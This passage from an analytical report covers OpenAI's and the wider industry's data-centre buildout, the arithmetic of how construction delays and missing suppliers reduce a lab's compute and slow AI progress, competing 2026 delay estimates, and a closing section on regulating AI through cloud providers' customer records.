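| End of 2023 to end of 2025 | 0.2 to 1.9 GW | 3.1-fold | 4.1-fold |
| End of 2025 to end of 2027 | 1.9 to 12 GW | 2.5-fold | about 3.3-fold |
| End of 2027 to end of 2030 | 12 to 30 GW | 1.4-fold | about 1.8-fold |

Even if everything opens on time, OpenAI's compute will grow much more slowly after 2027 than it did in 2024 and 2025.

In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI would have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. In September, Epoch AI was still using 1.9 gigawatts as OpenAI's latest disclosed capacity.

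OpenAI's larger figures describe capacity it has found or ordered. The April memo mentioned more than 8 gigawatts that OpenAI had "identified", and a source described a further 14 gigawatts within reach, according to taekim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. That spring OpenAI announced that it had met its 2029 goal of 10 gigawatts in the United States. It had contracted three of the ten in the previous 90 days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*, so much of the total cannot have been running. OpenAI has kept adding suppliers, and in November it agreed to rent 457 megawatts of AMD chips for six years, according to Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*.

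### How a lab divides its compute

Labs use compute for experiments, final training runs and inference. In experiments, researchers train many models, most of them small, to find out which methods and data work. A final training run produces a model that the lab releases.

Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which covers experiments and final training runs. It estimates that R&D had a larger share in 2024, when most R&D compute went to experiments. Anthropic still spent most of its compute budget on research and training in 2025.

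OpenAI's researchers did not lose compute when their share of it fell. Half of the fleet at the end of 2025 would have been more than twice what R&D had a year earlier, even if R&D had been using the entire fleet then.

A large final training run is harder to move than inference or experiments, because it needs many chips joined by very fast connections. Inference and most experiments can run on smaller clusters in different places. Friar writes that OpenAI trains its frontier models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper infrastructure. If a campus meant for the newest chips is late, the next large model may have to wait while ChatGPT keeps running on older machines.

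The lab can also move chips between uses, so a moderate overall shortage can become a severe one for the use it protects least. Suppose a lab planned for 100 units of compute, with 50 for inference, 40 for experiments and 10 for final runs, but only 75 arrive.

| What the lab protects | Inference | Experiments | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; all uses lose 25% | 37.5 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Inference | 50 | 20 | 5 |
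| Inference and final runs | 50 | 15 | 10 |
| All R&D | 25 | 40 | 10 |

A 25% shortage of computing capacity cuts experiments by more than 60% if the lab doesn't reduce the capacity for its customers or its next model. Customers would notice nothing at first, but later models would lack the improvements that the lost experiments might have found.

Friar argues that OpenAI's revenue is limited by compute, and that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster. Annualised revenue was $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, or about $10 billion per gigawatt of compute in each year. These figures are consistent with her argument, but they would look much the same if revenue growth had driven the growth in compute, since a company that triples its revenue can afford to rent three times as much compute.

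OpenAI's contract with Oracle costs about $13.3 billion per gigawatt per year. At OpenAI's 2025 revenue per gigawatt, a late Oracle building would save the company more in fees than it lost in revenue. Newer chips should bring in more revenue per gigawatt, but a delay can look harmless in a lab's accounts because about half the missing compute would have gone to R&D, which brings in revenue only later.

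### Two formulas

Suppose a lab's compute grows *g*-fold a year, so that an initial amount *C* becomes *C* × *g*^*t* after *t* years. If every building opens *d* months late, the lab has only as much compute on any date as it planned to have *d* months earlier, which is *C* × *g*^(*t* − *d*/12). Dividing this by the planned amount leaves *g*^(−*d*/12), so the missing fraction is:

1 − *g*^(−*d*/12)

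If a lab quadruples its compute every year, a six-month delay leaves it with 50% less compute than it planned for (1 − 4^(−1/2)).

A failed supplier causes a different problem. The rest of the programme is on time, but a fraction *s* of the planned compute is missing. The lab has (1 − *s*) × *C* × *g*^*t* and reaches the planned level *T* years late, when (1 − *s*) × *g*^*T* = 1. Solving for *T* gives:

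*T* = ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln *g*

If 25% of the compute is missing and *g* is 4, *T* is 0.288/1.386, or 0.21 years. The lab is about two and a half months late. The results for OpenAI's past and planned growth are:

| Growth in compute per year | Compute missing after a six-month slip | Delay if 25% is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (2024 and 2025) | 50% | 2.5 months |
| 3.3-fold (plan for 2026 and 2027) | 45% | 2.9 months |
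| 1.8-fold (plan for 2028 to 2030) | 25% | 5.9 months |

A fast-growing lab loses more compute when its data centre programme is delayed, but it replaces a missing supplier's compute sooner. As OpenAI's growth slows, losing a quarter of its compute would set it back by almost six months, up from two and a half.

Both formulas assume that growth is smooth, that all H100-equivalents are equally useful, and that the lab keeps growing at the planned rate after the delay. The second also assumes that the missing share stays the same. Existing chips keep running during a delay, so a six-month delay takes six months to have its full effect. At fourfold growth, the lab is 29% below plan after three months and 50% below after six. In practice, capacity arrives one building at a time, and a delay hurts a lab most when a training run was about to start in the late building.

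OpenAI may have had a shortfall of this kind in 2025. That September, The Information reported that OpenAI expected to end the year with about 2.4 gigawatts of capacity using Nvidia chips. Friar's figure of 1.9 gigawatts is 21% lower. With power tripling every year, that would put OpenAI about two and a half months behind its plan. But both figures could describe the same data centres if the 2.4 gigawatts included cooling and other overheads and the 1.9 included only the computers.

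### One late site and a late programme

Project Jupiter in New Mexico, which has buildings but no electricity, is one of OpenAI's largest planned campuses, with a critical IT load of about 1.5 gigawatts. On the growth path above, OpenAI would have about 16 gigawatts at the end of 2028. Without the entire campus, OpenAI would be 9% short and about two months behind. If the whole programme were a year late, it would be 44% short. A single 140-megawatt building in Shackelford County would be about 1% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2027, and losing it would put OpenAI roughly four days behind.

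These examples somewhat understate the importance of new sites, because new sites get the newest chips. If Project Jupiter's chips did 50% more work per watt than OpenAI's average chip, the campus would provide 14% of OpenAI's compute, and losing it would set the company back about three months.

A lab can have a late campus and still have more compute than a competitor. Later buildings at OpenAI's Abilene campus fell behind schedule, which let Amazon finish a gigawatt-scale campus for Anthropic in Indiana first, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026). But at the end of 2025, while both campuses were still under construction, OpenAI had nearly 50% more compute than Anthropic by Epoch AI's median estimates, because it rented from many other sites.

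A six-month slip in the whole programme could erase that lead. In an April memo, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic would have 7 to 8 gigawatts at the end of 2027. If OpenAI's power capacity grew 2.5-fold a year towards 12 gigawatts but ran six months late, OpenAI would have 7.6 gigawatts. Anthropic has ordered far more compute since the memo, so the margin may be even smaller.

Most of the programme would be late only if many sites had the same problem. Texas, home to three of the seven US Stargate sites, stopped approving gas power plants for data centres for about two months in autumn 2026. On 19 November it approved a plant of almost 2.6 gigawatts for Shackelford County. The developer's earlier permit had covered less than half of the power the campus needs (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way*). The state's governor-elect had promised during her campaign to pause all data centre permits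 until new rules were in place.

Candidates who favoured restrictions also won in Ohio and Georgia on 3 November. The next day OpenAI executives discussed whether to revise their 2027 capacity expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). They had announced no decision when the report appeared. On 6 November Friar told CNBC that OpenAI would continue its expansion (Reuters, *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep*, 2026).

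New restrictions in Ohio and Georgia would threaten OpenAI's 2030 target more than its 2027 one. Its Georgia campus has contracted for 3.2 gigawatts of electricity, but none of it arrives before 2028. The Ohio campus is planned to grow in stages to about 8 gigawatts by 2032. If half of that were due by 2030 and failed to arrive, OpenAI would reach its 30-gigawatt target more than five months late, because its planned power capacity will be growing only about 1.4-fold a year by then.

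The Ohio project also depends on Nvidia, which has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments there, according to *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* (Constantin, 2026). The article also reports that OpenAI put a new executive in charge of all its compute in October, after losing its data centre chief and several people who had worked on Stargate. Such turnover could slow many sites at once, though there is no evidence yet that it has.

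### What a lab can do with too little compute

Limiting use is the quickest response to a shortage of computing capacity. In March 2025, OpenAI restricted image generation in ChatGPT when a new feature was far more popular than expected. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that "our GPUs are melting". Limits let a lab choose whose use to cut, but if it sets them too late, the service fails for everyone. One user, taekim, wrote in April 2026 that excess demand often made Claude unusable. In a survey that November, most companies using Claude reported that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work.

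A lab can also raise prices. With 25% less compute for inference, it would need to charge a third more per unit to keep the same revenue, which works only if enough customers will pay. In its memo, OpenAI accused Anthropic of passing "the costs of short-sightedness on compute to customers", but OpenAI is a competitor. Epoch AI reported in May that suppliers had raised the hourly price of renting a chip by about 30% in 2026, and thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

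If a new model needs a lot of compute for each answer, the lab can delay its release or offer it to fewer people. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 first to subscribers on its most expensive plan. Altman said the company was "out of GPUs" and would offer the model more widely after adding tens of thousands more. The evidence that a shortage also limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos model is weaker. OpenAI's memo cited the analyst Ben Thompson, who suggested that a compute shortage may have influenced Anthropic's decision to give the model only to selected partners. Labs also restrict models for safety reasons, so a limited release alone does not show that chips were scarce.

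Cuts to experiments are harder for outsiders to see, because labs don't publish which experiments they cancel and customers don't notice at the time. Public evidence therefore probably understates how much shortages affect research relative to their effect on users.

When no single site is big enough for a final training run, a lab can split the run between several. Each site trains a copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly exchange what their copies have learned. Google trained its largest first-generation Gemini model across several data centres in 2023. The method needs fast links between the sites, because chips sit idle if they have to wait for data from elsewhere. It also gives limited protection against delays, since one late or faulty site can hold up the run unless the lab can continue without it.

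Labs can rent more compute at short notice, as Anthropic did from SpaceX at a high price, or look for smaller buildings. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that in September 2026 both labs were seeking sites of 20 to 30 megawatts while their gigawatt projects lagged. Such sites can open sooner because many are former factories that already have a grid connection, according to Bisnow. Replacing one gigawatt would take 33 to 50 of them. They suit inference much better than a large training run, so their main benefit may be to free bigger clusters for training.

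Sometimes a lab does better to give up on a site. OpenAI declined six more buildings at Abilene because the extra electricity was at least a year away, and planned to put Nvidia's next generation of chips in a different data centre, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas*. Newer chips can make up for part of a delay. If chips improve by a third a year, a building that opens a year late with the latest chips holds a third more compute than planned. This helps only if nobody has already bought the older chips for it.

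### How much slower compute growth would slow AI progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines a longer slowdown. It uses the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. An AI model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In the paper's model, more training compute extends the time horizon directly, and spending on compute also leads to better methods because researchers need chips to find them.

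Time horizons and compute both grew exponentially at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Under the model, this means the exponential growth rate of time horizons must be proportional to that of compute. METR estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months in that period. If compute was growing fourfold a year then and its growth slowed to 1.8-fold a year, each doubling would take ln 4/ln 1.8, or about 2.4, times as long, which is more than 16 months.

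When the researchers applied their model to a projection of OpenAI's compute, they found that AI models would be able to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the earlier trend suggested. By contrast, if OpenAI's entire programme slipped six months and then grew as planned, the same model would put OpenAI's capabilities about six months behind, and the gap would not widen.

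The model's most important assumption is that better methods depend on more compute. It therefore assumes that AI systems will not improve AI research so quickly that progress speeds up without additional chips. The experimental evidence behind this assumption was limited, and the steady historical trend cannot settle the question because compute and methods improved together throughout.

Epoch AI expects slower growth in compute to slow progress but not stop it. If companies stopped increasing their investment in chips and data centres, the stock of compute would still grow for years, and the chips would keep improving. Labs can also train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

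Growing use of AI may take compute away from research before then. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla modelled how many tokens (the words and word pieces that models process) the world's chips could serve. According to Bogaart and colleagues, they estimated that supply was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold, though the two are difficult to compare directly. If supply and demand started out equal, supply would cover only 30 to 40% of demand a year later at unchanged prices. Prices would rise and some customers would use less, so actual use could not keep growing that fast. But a lab with customers waiting would have a strong reason to move chips from running experiments to serving customers, and each late building would make it harder to do both.

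Evidence from late 2026 suggests that methods can improve much faster than the 2019–2025 trend. On 22 November, OpenAI (2026) published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute and data, would suggest a slowdown.

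OpenAI's total compute was probably growing about fourfold in 2026, much as it had in the two previous years. Better methods are therefore a more likely explanation for the faster fall in loss than more chips, unless OpenAI moved a much larger share of its chips to pretraining. However, the record covers one kind of text at one lab, and a faster fall in loss does not mean that models became useful seven times faster.

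The delay formula can include better methods. Suppose they make each chip *a* times as effective every year, so that effective compute grows *g* × *a*-fold. If methods keep improving while the buildings run *d* months late, the lab's models are late by:

*d* × ln *g* / (ln *g* + ln *a*)

| Yearly gain from methods | Delay to models from a six-month slip, with compute growing fourfold |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
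| 3-fold | 3.3 months |
| 10-fold | 2.3 months |

If finding better methods requires compute, as Whitfill and his co-authors assume, late buildings delay those methods too, and the models are late by the full six months. The true delay probably lies between these cases. OpenAI thinks AI could conceivably produce a surge of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Late buildings would then matter less for reaching any given level of capability, but AI systems doing research also need chips, both to run on and to test their ideas. A lab short of compute would therefore benefit less from such a surge than a rival whose buildings had opened on time.

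## How much of the capacity planned for 2026 is late

Published estimates of how much of 2026's new data centre capacity would open late ranged from a few per cent to half. The companies behind them counted different projects and defined "late" differently. By the end of November there was also evidence that more capacity had opened in the United States than the gloomier headlines had led people to expect.

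### What each estimate counts

Sightline Climate, which sells data on energy projects, published the best-known estimate in February 2026. It tracks 777 data centres above 50 megawatts announced since 2024. About 140 of them, with at least 16 gigawatts of capacity, were due to open in 2026. Sightline Climate (2026) found that only about 5 gigawatts was under construction. The other 11 had only been announced, and such data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build. It concluded that 30 to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 was unlikely to open by the end of the year.

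Those 140 projects are spread around the world, which headlines about American data centres often left out. Reporters also disagreed about what the percentage measures. Sightline applies it to capacity, while Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, applies it to projects. The two percentages can differ widely. If a list has nine sites of 100 megawatts and one of 1,000 megawatts, and only the largest is late, 10% of the projects are late but 53% of the capacity is.

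Sightline's figures don't fit together very well. It forecast that 30 to 50% of the 16 gigawatts planned for 2026 would be late, which means 8 to 11.2 gigawatts would open on time. The sites under construction could supply 5 of those, so the other 3 to 6.2 would have to come from projects that nobody had started by February. At normal building speeds, none of those projects could open in 2026, so 11 of the 16 gigawatts, or 69%, would be late. The forecast makes sense only if builders were further along than Sightline's data showed.

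That spring, SynMax expected about 40% of US sites to miss their 2026 dates by more than three months, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware. Its analysts look for cleared land and foundations in satellite images, then check what they see against permits, company statements and interviews. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) defines a delay as the gap between progress on the ground and the opening date a company gave investors, or the date in a partner's database. A company that promises an impossible date is therefore late by this measure even if its builders work at normal speed.

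The different cut-offs also change which buildings count as late. A building due in January 2026 that opens in June is late only by SynMax's cut-off, while one due in December that opens the following February is late only by Sightline's.

정 reports that in October the Financial Times cited a regulatory-information company's count of at least 47 large US projects that had been held up, withdrawn or refused approval during the year. The count comes without a total, and dividing it by Sightline's 140 would be meaningless because it covers one country and may include projects that were never due in 2026. It also combines delayed projects with those that were withdrawn or rejected. According to Latitude Media (2026), Sightline had found only nine cancellations by February, though its analyst Olivia Wang told Hiar that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead.

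| Estimate | Sample | Meaning of "late" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate, February | About 140 projects worldwide, each above 50 MW | Not open by the end of 2026 | 30–50% of capacity |
| SynMax, spring | US sites seen by satellite | More than three months behind | About 40% of sites |
| Regulatory-information company, October | Large US projects | Delayed, withdrawn or refused | At least 47 projects |
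| SemiAnalysis, June | North American sites it considers realistic | Change in its own end-2026 forecast over six months | About 1% for hyperscalers' own buildings, under 5% for rented ones |

A fifth estimate is almost certainly not independent of Sightline's. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported in July that a firm called Currence expected 30 to 50% of capacity to be late. Currence also counted 777 sites, 190 gigawatts announced, 16 gigawatts due in 2026 and 5 gigawatts under construction, the same figures Sightline had given five months earlier.

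### SemiAnalysis's objection

The claim that half of the US data centre capacity planned for 2026 has been cancelled came from a Bloomberg article of 1 April, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). Bloomberg used Sightline's figures for the United States, which showed about 12 gigawatts due in 2026 and 5 under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues replied that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 gigawatts for themselves, excluding projects by outside developers. Their publisher, SemiAnalysis, sells its own forecast of data centre construction.

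They also argued that most of the capacity counted as late had never been likely to open in 2026. One company announced a 5-gigawatt Texas campus called Data City, with 300 megawatts to open in 2026, but satellite images showed no work. Another developer, Cloudburst, planned 1.2 gigawatts in San Marcos, Texas, but only 50 megawatts of it for 2026. Some public estimates put the whole 1.2 gigawatts in that year, which makes the delay look 24 times as large as it is.

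SemiAnalysis moves a project out of the high-risk group once the developer has at least two, and preferably all three, of land, a definite source of power and approved permits. Deposits on equipment with long delivery times also count in the project's favour. Projects that don't meet this standard appear in SemiAnalysis's forecast in 2028 or later, if at all.

This answers the headlines well but Sightline less well, because Sightline had already separated announced projects from those under construction. Both firms expected many of the unstarted sites to miss 2026. Sightline calls those sites late because the developers had promised them for 2026, while SemiAnalysis doesn't, because it never believed the promises.

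SemiAnalysis's steady forecast is also weaker evidence than it looks. A forecast can stay the same for six months and still be wrong, and one that leaves out the riskiest projects will move less. Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that they predicted CoreWeave's 1.7 gigawatts of active power at the end of 2026, but that figure is still only the company's target. Their record on individual sites is more persuasive. They warned clients about the Denton delay before CoreWeave announced it, and by June they had moved their forecast for first power at Oracle's New Mexico campus to 2029, well after Oracle's date.

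Neither sample represents every supplier. SemiAnalysis's figures are the better guide to data centres that Microsoft and Amazon build for themselves. Anthropic's conditional contracts with Lambda and Nscale look more like the projects on Sightline's list, and Wang told Latitude Media that delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer developers.

All four firms sell data or analysis, and none has published a full list of projects that outsiders could check in January. SynMax offers readers a company-by-company breakdown of delays in its article, and SemiAnalysis keeps its next predicted delay for subscribers. Such firms gain when clients fear surprises, if they sell warnings, or trust their predictions, if they sell forecasts. These interests are reasons to prefer counts of finished buildings to the firms' estimates, though they don't prove the estimates wrong.

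### What opened in 2026

The best public figures on completions come from Goldman Sachs, which uses facility-level data from the firm Aterio. The figures cover all US data centres, including those that do no AI work. *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (Goldman Sachs, 2026) reports additions of 6.4 gigawatts in 2024, 8.5 in 2025 and 2.2 in the first quarter of 2026. In May, Goldman Sachs expected another 11.5 by December, for a 2026 total of about 13.6.

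That forecast already allowed for delays. In the past, about 72% of data centres due within four quarters had opened on time, but Goldman assumed 60% would in the coming year because of shortages. If 11.5 gigawatts is 60% of what developers had scheduled for the last three quarters of the year, they had scheduled about 19 gigawatts for those quarters and about 21 for the full year.

By 24 November, US data centre capacity had risen by nearly 30% since January, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026), a Reuters story about a new Goldman note. Goldman's May figures imply a total of about 45 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so roughly 13 gigawatts had opened by then. In the note, Goldman forecasts that 18 gigawatts will open over the full year, as 中财网's *高盛预测2028数据中心电力需求激增近三倍* (2026) reports. Reaching that would take another 5 gigawatts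 in the last five weeks, more than twice what opened in the first quarter. The forecast looks optimistic, although developers aim for year-end dates and the count may lag behind the openings.

How good this result is depends on which list of planned capacity we compare it with. According to The Register, the investment bank Jefferies counted 24 gigawatts planned in the United States for 2026, half of it under construction.

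| US capacity due in 2026 | List | Share if 13 GW opens | Share if 18 GW opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline, as Bloomberg used it | 12 GW | 108% | 150% |
| Implied by Goldman's May forecast | 21 GW | 61% | 84% |
| Jefferies | 24 GW | 54% | 75% |

By November, more capacity had opened than Sightline's US list contained. The list leaves out sites of 50 megawatts or less and those announced before 2024, so SemiAnalysis was right that it is a poor measure of the national total. But many of the listed projects could be late, because the capacity that opened may have been at other sites. On the two longer lists, between 16% and 46% of the capacity would not open in 2026. Goldman's assumption of 40% falls within that range, as does most of Sightline's estimated range.

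New buildings also filled at once. The property company CBRE reports that capacity in the main US markets it tracks reached 10.9 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, with 1.4% of it vacant (Vincent, 2026). That is about 150 megawatts, so a single late building could have as much capacity as all the vacant space its tenant might use instead.

The delays may show up more clearly in 2027. In October Goldman raised its forecast of US capacity at the end of 2026 from 59 gigawatts to 64, and cut its forecast for the end of 2027 from 95 to 90, according to 央广网's *美国数据中心抵制声浪愈演愈烈？* (2026). Expected additions for 2027 therefore fell from about 36 gigawatts to 26. Half of that drop could be capacity arriving earlier than expected. The other half is capacity that Goldman no longer expects by the end of 2027.

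SynMax found a similar pattern in June. Several projects were ahead of their public dates, but about 4.5 gigawatts had slipped to late 2027. Half of the projects promised for the last quarter of 2025 had cleared their land about 18 months beforehand, but many of those promised for the last quarter of 2027 had not done so at the same stage.

SemiAnalysis was much more optimistic. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) defended a forecast of 43 gigawatts in 2027 against the investor Brad Gerstner's guess of 25. It identified more than 24 gigawatts at 40 campuses in advanced construction, most with cooling and electrical equipment already in place outside. At Goldman's historical on-time rate of 72%, those campuses would supply about 17 gigawatts. Gerstner would then be right only if several hundred other advanced sites added no more than 8 gigawatts in total, so his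 guess looks low if the satellite readings are correct. The readings support the forecast of 43 less strongly, because it needs 19 gigawatts from other campuses even if all 40 open on time. Goldman's forecast of 26 gigawatts covers only the United States, and SemiAnalysis's may cover a different region.

### Building a forecast from a list of projects

A forecaster can avoid much of this argument by giving each project its own chance of opening on time, based on how far along it is. The chances in this example are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for real ones.

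| Stage at the start of the year | Planned | On time | Late | Never built | Expected this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling equipment installed | 4 GW | 90% | 10% | 0% | 3.6 GW |
| Shell under construction | 6 GW | 60% | 35% | 5% | 3.6 GW |
| Land and permits only | 6 GW | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.6 GW |
| Total | 16 GW | | | | 7.8 GW |

Just under half of the 16 gigawatts opens on time. Of the remaining 8.2 gigawatts, about 6.1 opens late and 2.1 never opens. Forecasts for the following year will be too low if they count all 8.2 gigawatts as lost, and too high if they count it all as late.

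The expected total is only the middle of a range. Suppose a list has 20 projects of 0.8 gigawatts, each with a 60% chance of opening on time. The planned total is again 16 gigawatts and the expected total is 20 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 9.6. For *n* equal projects of size *c*, each with probability *p* of being on time and with a correlation *ρ* between any two, the standard deviation of the total is:

*c* × √( *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*) )

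If the delays are independent, *ρ* is zero and the standard deviation is 0.8 × √4.8, or about 1.8 gigawatts. With a correlation of 0.3, the last bracket becomes 6.7 and the standard deviation rises to 4.5 gigawatts. Spreading the same 16 gigawatts over more projects greatly reduces the standard deviation if the delays are independent, but hardly changes it if they are correlated.

| Projects | Expected total | Standard deviation, independent | Standard deviation, correlation 0.3 |
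|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 0.8 GW | 9.6 GW | 1.8 GW | 4.5 GW |
| 140 of 0.11 GW | 9.6 GW | 0.7 GW | 4.3 GW |

A correlation of 0.3 would result if good and bad years were equally likely, with 87% of projects opening on time in good years and 33% in bad ones. The average would still be 60%. But the capacity opening on time would be about 13.9 gigawatts in a good year and 5.3 in a bad one, so it would not be close to the expected 9.6 gigawatts in either.

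Shared shortages cause bad years of this kind. In June, makers of bushings, a part that large transformers need, were quoting delivery times of three to five years, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. If a factory falls further behind, it delays projects by different developers in different states. SemiAnalysis also estimates that spare generating capacity on US grids is close to zero and will be negative by 2027, which affects every site that relies on the grid. Politics can also affect many projects at once. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that the November elections put 191 gigawatts of planned capacity at new risk, mainly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

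Some shortages make the total easier to predict, even though they make individual projects harder to predict. If factories ship exactly enough transformers for 12 of the 20 projects, and the next in the queue immediately replaces any buyer that drops out, then exactly 12 projects open. The delays are then slightly negatively correlated (−1/19), and the standard deviation of the total is zero. The total is uncertain again if nobody knows how many transformers the factories will ship.

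No one in the dispute has published an estimate of the actual correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, the share of projects opening on time would typically swing by about 27 percentage points from year to year. Goldman's long-run average is 72% on time, and Sightline found that 26% of expected capacity was late in 2025, which leaves 74% on time. Such similar figures suggest that 0.3 is too high for ordinary years, but they come from different samples and predate the worst shortages.

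### Delays and the growth of world compute

Late projects reduce the amount of capacity in any year, but they don't necessarily slow its growth. Suppose developers plan to open 8 gigawatts in the first year, 16 in the second and 32 in the third. Of each year's planned capacity, 60% opens on time, 30% opens a year late and 10% never opens. Then 0.6 × 16 + 0.3 × 8 = 12 gigawatts open in the second year, and 24 open in the third. The amount opened is a quarter below plan in both years, but it still doubles from the second year to the third.

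Growth slows when delays get worse. If only 40% of the third year's projects open on time, completions are 17.6 gigawatts, up 47% from the year before instead of 100%. If the missing projects are late rather than cancelled, most of the shortfall is made up in the fourth year, when growth is faster than planned. Before reducing a growth rate that already reflects years of ordinary delays, a forecaster should check whether the share of late projects is rising and how many of them have been cancelled.

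Epoch AI bases its forecasts on past growth. It estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Hyperscalers' investment was growing about 70% a year, and chips were getting about 30% more cost-effective. Together, these trends would multiply the compute bought each year by about 2.2. Epoch expects total growth of two- to threefold. It estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025.

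In Epoch's illustration, those two labs' share rises from 20% to about 80% within five years because they grow fourfold a year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world total grows threefold. Their share after *t* years is 20% × (4/3)^*t*, so the result is very sensitive to the two growth rates.

| Labs' growth per year | World growth per year | Years from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 4.8 |
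| 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.9 |
| 3.3-fold | 2.5-fold | 5.0 |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | Never |

Epoch calls the illustration naive and uses it to show that the labs' compute cannot keep growing faster than the world's total. Once the labs use most of that total, they can grow only as fast as it does. Keeping up fourfold growth would then mean more than doubling investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

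Electricity forecasts suggest that the slowdown could come earlier. The International Energy Agency projects that data centres will roughly double their electricity use by 2030 and warns that grid constraints could delay planned sites. 央广网 notes that data centres cluster in a few areas, so they strain local grids much more than their share of world electricity use would suggest.

Goldman is more optimistic than the agency, which expects capacity to double. In early November Goldman raised its forecast of world data centre capacity in 2030 from 217 gigawatts to 273, according to 中金在线's *高盛大幅上调全球数据中心容量预测* (2026). That would be 2.7 times the 103 gigawatts of 2025.

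A rough conversion makes both forecasts comparable with Epoch's. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 need about 20 gigawatts, at roughly a kilowatt each. If AI accounts for three-quarters of the growth in both forecasts, AI capacity would reach almost 150 gigawatts in 2030 on Goldman's figures. The agency's forecast of a doubling implies about 100 gigawatts, if data centres draw the same fraction of their capacity as they do now. With chips doing a third more computation per watt each year, the world's compute would grow 1.8- to 2-fold a year, well short of threefold.

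OpenAI's target of 30 gigawatts would then be 20 to 30% of the world's AI capacity in 2030, about twice its share at the end of 2025. If Anthropic matched it, the two would together have 40 to 60%. Reaching 80% would take far more capacity than OpenAI has planned, or much less building by everyone else.

The effect of delays on the labs' share of compute depends on whose buildings are late. In Epoch's illustration, the two labs have 41% of world compute after two and a half years. If every data centre opened six months late, they would have 36%, the share they would otherwise have had six months earlier. If only the labs' buildings were late, they would have half the compute they had planned, and their share would be about 26%. The labs depend heavily on new campuses and young suppliers, so a general shortage will probably hurt them more than Google or Microsoft, which already have large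 fleets running.

Late buildings reduce compute only if the chips for them exist. If chip makers produce enough for 20 gigawatts in a year and 25 gigawatts of buildings is due, 5 gigawatts of buildings can be late without reducing compute, as long as the chips can go to the buildings that are ready. In October, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues thought the shortage could move from buildings to chips. In that case, a forecast based on satellite images of construction sites would overstate how much compute the labs would get, even if every building opened on time.

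## Regulating AI through cloud providers: the US customer-identification proposal

Sastry and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can oversee advanced AI better through compute than through data, algorithms or trained models, because compute is easier to find, measure and withhold. Large-scale AI needs thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a lot of power, and such a building is hard to hide. Officials can count the chips and the hours they run. Suppliers can also refuse to sell or rent chips, whereas data, algorithms and models are hard to take back once someone has copied them. A few companies dominate key steps in making the chips, so a government needs the cooperation of only a handful. It could then see who was training large models, influence who built them and when, and punish violations by cutting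 off the supply of compute.

Cloud providers matter to this plan because they deal directly with the labs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) gives the providers four roles.

| Role | What the provider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and data centres from theft and attack | Guards a customer's trained model |
| Record keeper | Keeps information on customers and their use of chips | Stores names and chip-hours |
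| Verifier | Checks what customers declare | Compares a declared training run with the bill |
| Enforcer | Acts against customers that break the rules | Suspends an account |

A provider can estimate the size of a training run largely from information it already has:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

At 16-bit precision, an H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that, it needs about 7 million H100-hours to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in EU law. This is equivalent to running 10,000 H100s for 29 days. The provider knows the number of chips and hours from its billing records, so the main uncertainty is the share of peak speed the run achieved.

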